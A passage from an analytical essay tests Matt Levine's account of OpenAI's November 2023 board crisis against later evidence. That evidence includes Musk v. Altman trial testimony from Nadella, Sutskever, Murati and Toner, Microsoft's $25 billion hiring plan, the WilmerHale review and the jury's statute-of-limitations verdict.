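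Some of the people addressing investors think the control is real and worry about it. OpenAI has begun the process of going public, and the law professor Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, warned buyers that "mission" directors control the company, do not answer to investors, and may sacrifice profits for humanity's benefit. He compared them with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whom Unilever could not remove after it bought the ice-cream maker. Levine gave nearly the same warning in November 2023, but about capped shares rather than ordinary ones.

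By June 2026, Levine was writing about a different contest, between founders and outsiders. In *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, Levine (2026) wrote that the founders of AI companies place a high value on not surrendering control to outside investors or boards, both because they love control, as technology founders generally do, and because they believe their technology is too dangerous to fall into the wrong hands. On this view, investors and boards are both outsiders, and a founder who has beaten one doesn't particularly want to hand the company to the other.

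OpenAI's public shareholders would also have to contend with the Foundation. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company's board through its Class N stock. After selling, it would no longer lose any of its own money by telling the company to earn less.

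## Does the later evidence support Levine's explanation?

Levine wrote his first two columns during the crisis, when he had to guess at most people's motives from public statements. Much better evidence came out in spring 2026, when several of the people involved testified in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, arguing that they had betrayed the charity's mission in order to make money.

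The witnesses had a lot at stake. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft had pushed the nonprofit around, and Microsoft, as a defendant, wanted to show that it hadn't. So the messages people sent in 2023 are often more useful than their later explanations in court.

### What had Microsoft prepared?

Nadella's testimony on 11 May 2026 suggests that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was more serious than outsiders could have known at the time. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the firing, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary to employ them. Microsoft estimated that hiring Altman, his leadership team and many of the employees would cost nearly $25 billion, because it would have to match their salaries and equity.

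That is almost twice the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested in or promised to OpenAI. Split evenly among all 770 employees, it comes to about $32 million each, though senior researchers would presumably have received far more and most people far less.

The estimate is also relevant to whether the staff's threat was believable, because leaving would have cost them much less if Microsoft was going to replace the equity they stood to lose. But the employees mentioned only jobs in their letter, and it is unclear how many signers knew Microsoft might match their shares or believed it would.

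Nadella said he had worried that employees would leave in large numbers. He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's AI company, xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft already had the data centres and rights to the technology, but it still thought the people might be worth another $25 billion. This is good evidence that the researchers' labour gave them power in its own right, even against the biggest investor.

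Sutskever's testimony the same day showed that the researchers needed capital too. The judge asked him whether OpenAI could have made its technology powerful without a lot of money. He replied that it was "the difference between an ant and a cat", and that without funding "there is no big computer".

### Who chose the new directors?

On 21 November 2023, the day of the agreement that brought him back, Altman was texting about possible directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The candidates' names were blacked out in an earlier release of these messages, but GeekWire reported the names when lawyers introduced an unredacted copy during Nadella's testimony.

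The Microsoft executives considered more than a dozen possible directors. Scott called Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where Gordon had been a director for 14 years. OpenAI might have had its own reasons to avoid directors with links to a rival, but Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both candidates because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

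Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

By evening, Altman was proposing the board that later took over: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith thought Summers was smart but "so mercurial", and too risky. Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but said he would accept it to save the company, and asked the others whether they could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

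Nadella argued in his defence that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored anything Microsoft suggested. When a lawyer asked what Microsoft could have done if the board had ignored it, he answered, "None." He was right about Microsoft's legal rights, and the result partly supports him, because Microsoft put forward 13 or 14 names, according to The American Bazaar, and none of its preferred candidates joined the board at first.

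Still, Altman asked whether Microsoft could accept the deal, which suggests that its agreement mattered. The messages are evidence that Microsoft influenced Altman's side of the negotiation. They are much weaker evidence that it influenced the old directors, who were on the other side and whose consent Altman needed. His irritation with the terms suggests that the directors were getting something in return.

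Sue Desmond-Hellmann's appointment is the best example of a longer-lasting influence. Nadella suggested her in the texts, and she became a director in March 2024. But she had run the Gates Foundation and sat on the boards of Facebook and Pfizer, so OpenAI could easily have thought of her without his help.

Microsoft also got its non-voting observer, who could attend board meetings and see the information the directors received. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft probably lost little influence by doing so, since OpenAI still depended on its data centres.

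### Why did the staff back Altman?

Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert at UCLA and a co-author of *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, gave a financial explanation in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024), an interview with Rob Wiblin. Of course the employees wanted Altman back, she said, "because they all have an interest in the for-profit". She added that OpenAI had moved the nonprofit's original employees to the for-profit, which left few people to stand up for the charity.

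Money surely mattered to employees who were weeks away from selling shares. But they also had colleagues they liked, research they wanted to finish and jobs they might lose. All of these were reasons to sign the letter, so knowing that 97% of the staff signed doesn't help much in telling the motives apart. The later signatures are especially hard to interpret, because adding a name to a list of 500 takes much less conviction than being among the first.

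The cases of Sutskever and Murati are more informative, because both supported Altman's return despite having serious complaints about him. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". He put the evidence into a 52-page document at the board's request. He had also talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman.

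Sutskever said he changed sides because he felt that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", as CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reported. He could have done so for that reason without changing his mind about Altman's honesty. He also said he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and did not know at first about Microsoft's plans or the staff revolt.

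Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, so he had a large financial reason to want the company to survive. But he presumably already owned a substantial stake when he voted to fire Altman. The chance that the firing would wreck the company then rose sharply over the weekend.

Sutskever's change of mind fits Levine's second column better than his original vote did. Levine expected insiders to be too conflicted to destroy OpenAI, and Sutskever was a director who worked there. He was willing to remove the chief executive, but unlike the three outside directors, he backed out when doing so seemed likely to destroy the company. He is only one person, and he may be describing his motives too favorably, but he acted much as Levine expected insiders to act.

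According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Murati similarly testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had wanted Altman to continue as chief executive despite her concerns. Personal loyalty seems a poor explanation for the actions of either of them, though it may well explain those of many of their colleagues.

The staff also may not have wanted to carry out their threat. In December 2023, Hays and colleagues reported for Business Insider that OpenAI's employees very much did not want to work for Microsoft. If so, many of them signed in the hope of never having to go. The threat could still work, because the directors would have lost most of the company's staff if they had treated it as a bluff and been wrong.

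The later evidence supports Levine's explanation of why the staff had power, but it gives less support to any single account of why they used it. Fear that OpenAI would collapse could unite people who wanted to sell their shares, people who wanted to continue the research and people who had been trying to get rid of Altman.

### Did the board bring about its own defeat?

A rival explanation is that the directors had a reasonable case against Altman but wasted it by handling his firing badly. They gave Microsoft about a minute's warning and gave the staff one vague sentence about his candour.

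In video testimony, Toner said the board acted because of "a pattern of behavior", not a single cause. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. The directors had begun to consider firing him after Sutskever came to them with his own concerns. On the stand, Altman rejected the accusations and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported both accounts in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

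A pattern of small deceptions is harder to explain in a press release than a theft, and the directors made little attempt to explain it. Nadella, who called the episode "amateur city", testified that he first wanted to find out whether there had been fraud, a security problem or other serious misconduct, and that nobody on the board ever gave him a specific answer.

A fuller explanation would probably have helped, especially on the Friday. The staff complained in their letter that the directors had never given them written evidence, although Sutskever had given the board 52 pages of it. Some employees might have hesitated to sign if they had seen even a few of his examples. But the directors would have had to reveal a colleague's confidential complaints, and Altman would have disputed them.

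It is less clear that an explanation could have saved the board by Monday. Sutskever and Murati knew far more about the complaints than most staff, and both still ended up wanting Altman back. Once hundreds of people were ready to leave, even someone who believed every accusation had a good reason to support his return.

The board's haste also partly supports Levine's view. If Platformer's sources were right about the reason for it, the directors skipped a proper inquiry because they feared Altman's practical power, meaning the support he could get from people with money and from staff who could leave. Their secrecy then made it easier for him to win that support. A company with a less essential chief executive and more replaceable staff could probably have survived an equally clumsy firing.

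The directors did look for replacements. Sutskever confirmed that after the firing, the remaining directors met Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "not excited" about it. A merger might have provided executives and researchers who did not depend on Altman, but OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's computers. The plan would also have been more useful if the board had had it ready before the firing.

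### What did the WilmerHale review find?

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the firing, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

In *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, Gerut (2024) took the second finding to mean that the board should not have fired Altman, but the finding's wording is weaker than that. A board can be entitled to fire someone without being obliged to, and WilmerHale's two findings are consistent with the view that the directors could reasonably have either fired him or kept him.

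According to the summary, the firing followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's development, its finances, or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public statement on 17 November had accurately described their reasons. These findings count against Levine's suggestion that the board thought Altman was commercialising AI too aggressively, which somewhat weakens his second column.

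Some of the later evidence still supports Levine's explanation. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely, and a part-time board overseeing a dangerous technology needs a chief executive who tells it the truth. Toner's complaint about resistance to oversight is fairly close to the conflict Levine described, although it was about Altman and not the researchers.

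WilmerHale criticised the directors for firing Altman on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. It also found that they expected the firing to ease internal management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilise the company. This finding supports Levine's main argument more than anything else in the summary. The directors understood their legal powers but misjudged how much the company depended on people who could refuse to cooperate.

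After the review, the new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. It also added three outside directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

The public has been unable to check much of this. Gerut pointed out at the time that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale had never produced a written report. That is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 announcement, in which the company said the firm "briefed the Special Committee several times" but mentioned no document. The committee was part of the new board, and Taylor and Summers, who had chosen the firm, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back.

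Because WilmerHale reported orally, outsiders can't check whether the committee summarised its work fairly. The lack of a document doesn't show that WilmerHale did that work badly. Law firms sometimes report orally to keep sensitive findings confidential, and witnesses may speak more freely if they don't expect to read their words in the press. But material that has come out since makes the fairness of the summary a more pressing question. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz describing memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

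The negative findings therefore deserve some caution. The claim that the firing wasn't about safety has support outside the summary, because Toner and Sutskever also described Altman's honesty as the main issue. The judgement that his conduct did not require removal is harder to assess without knowing what WilmerHale thought he had done.

### What did the jury decide?

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit as much as $150 billion, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours and found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

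Musk's two remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, had time limits of two and three years, according to The Ringer (2026). He had filed the federal case in August 2024. The verdict therefore depended on events no later than August 2022, more than a year before the board fired Altman.

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limits (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict is not evidence for either side on that point. The judge had also restricted questions about the 2025 restructuring because it happened after Musk sued.

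A ruling on the mission would not have settled Levine's question, because a court could have decided that OpenAI broke its promises to Musk without explaining why the directors lost in November 2023. The testimony helps answer that question, whatever the result of the case.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported it. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, Ghosh, a law professor, was not sure the courts would ever reach the underlying issues.
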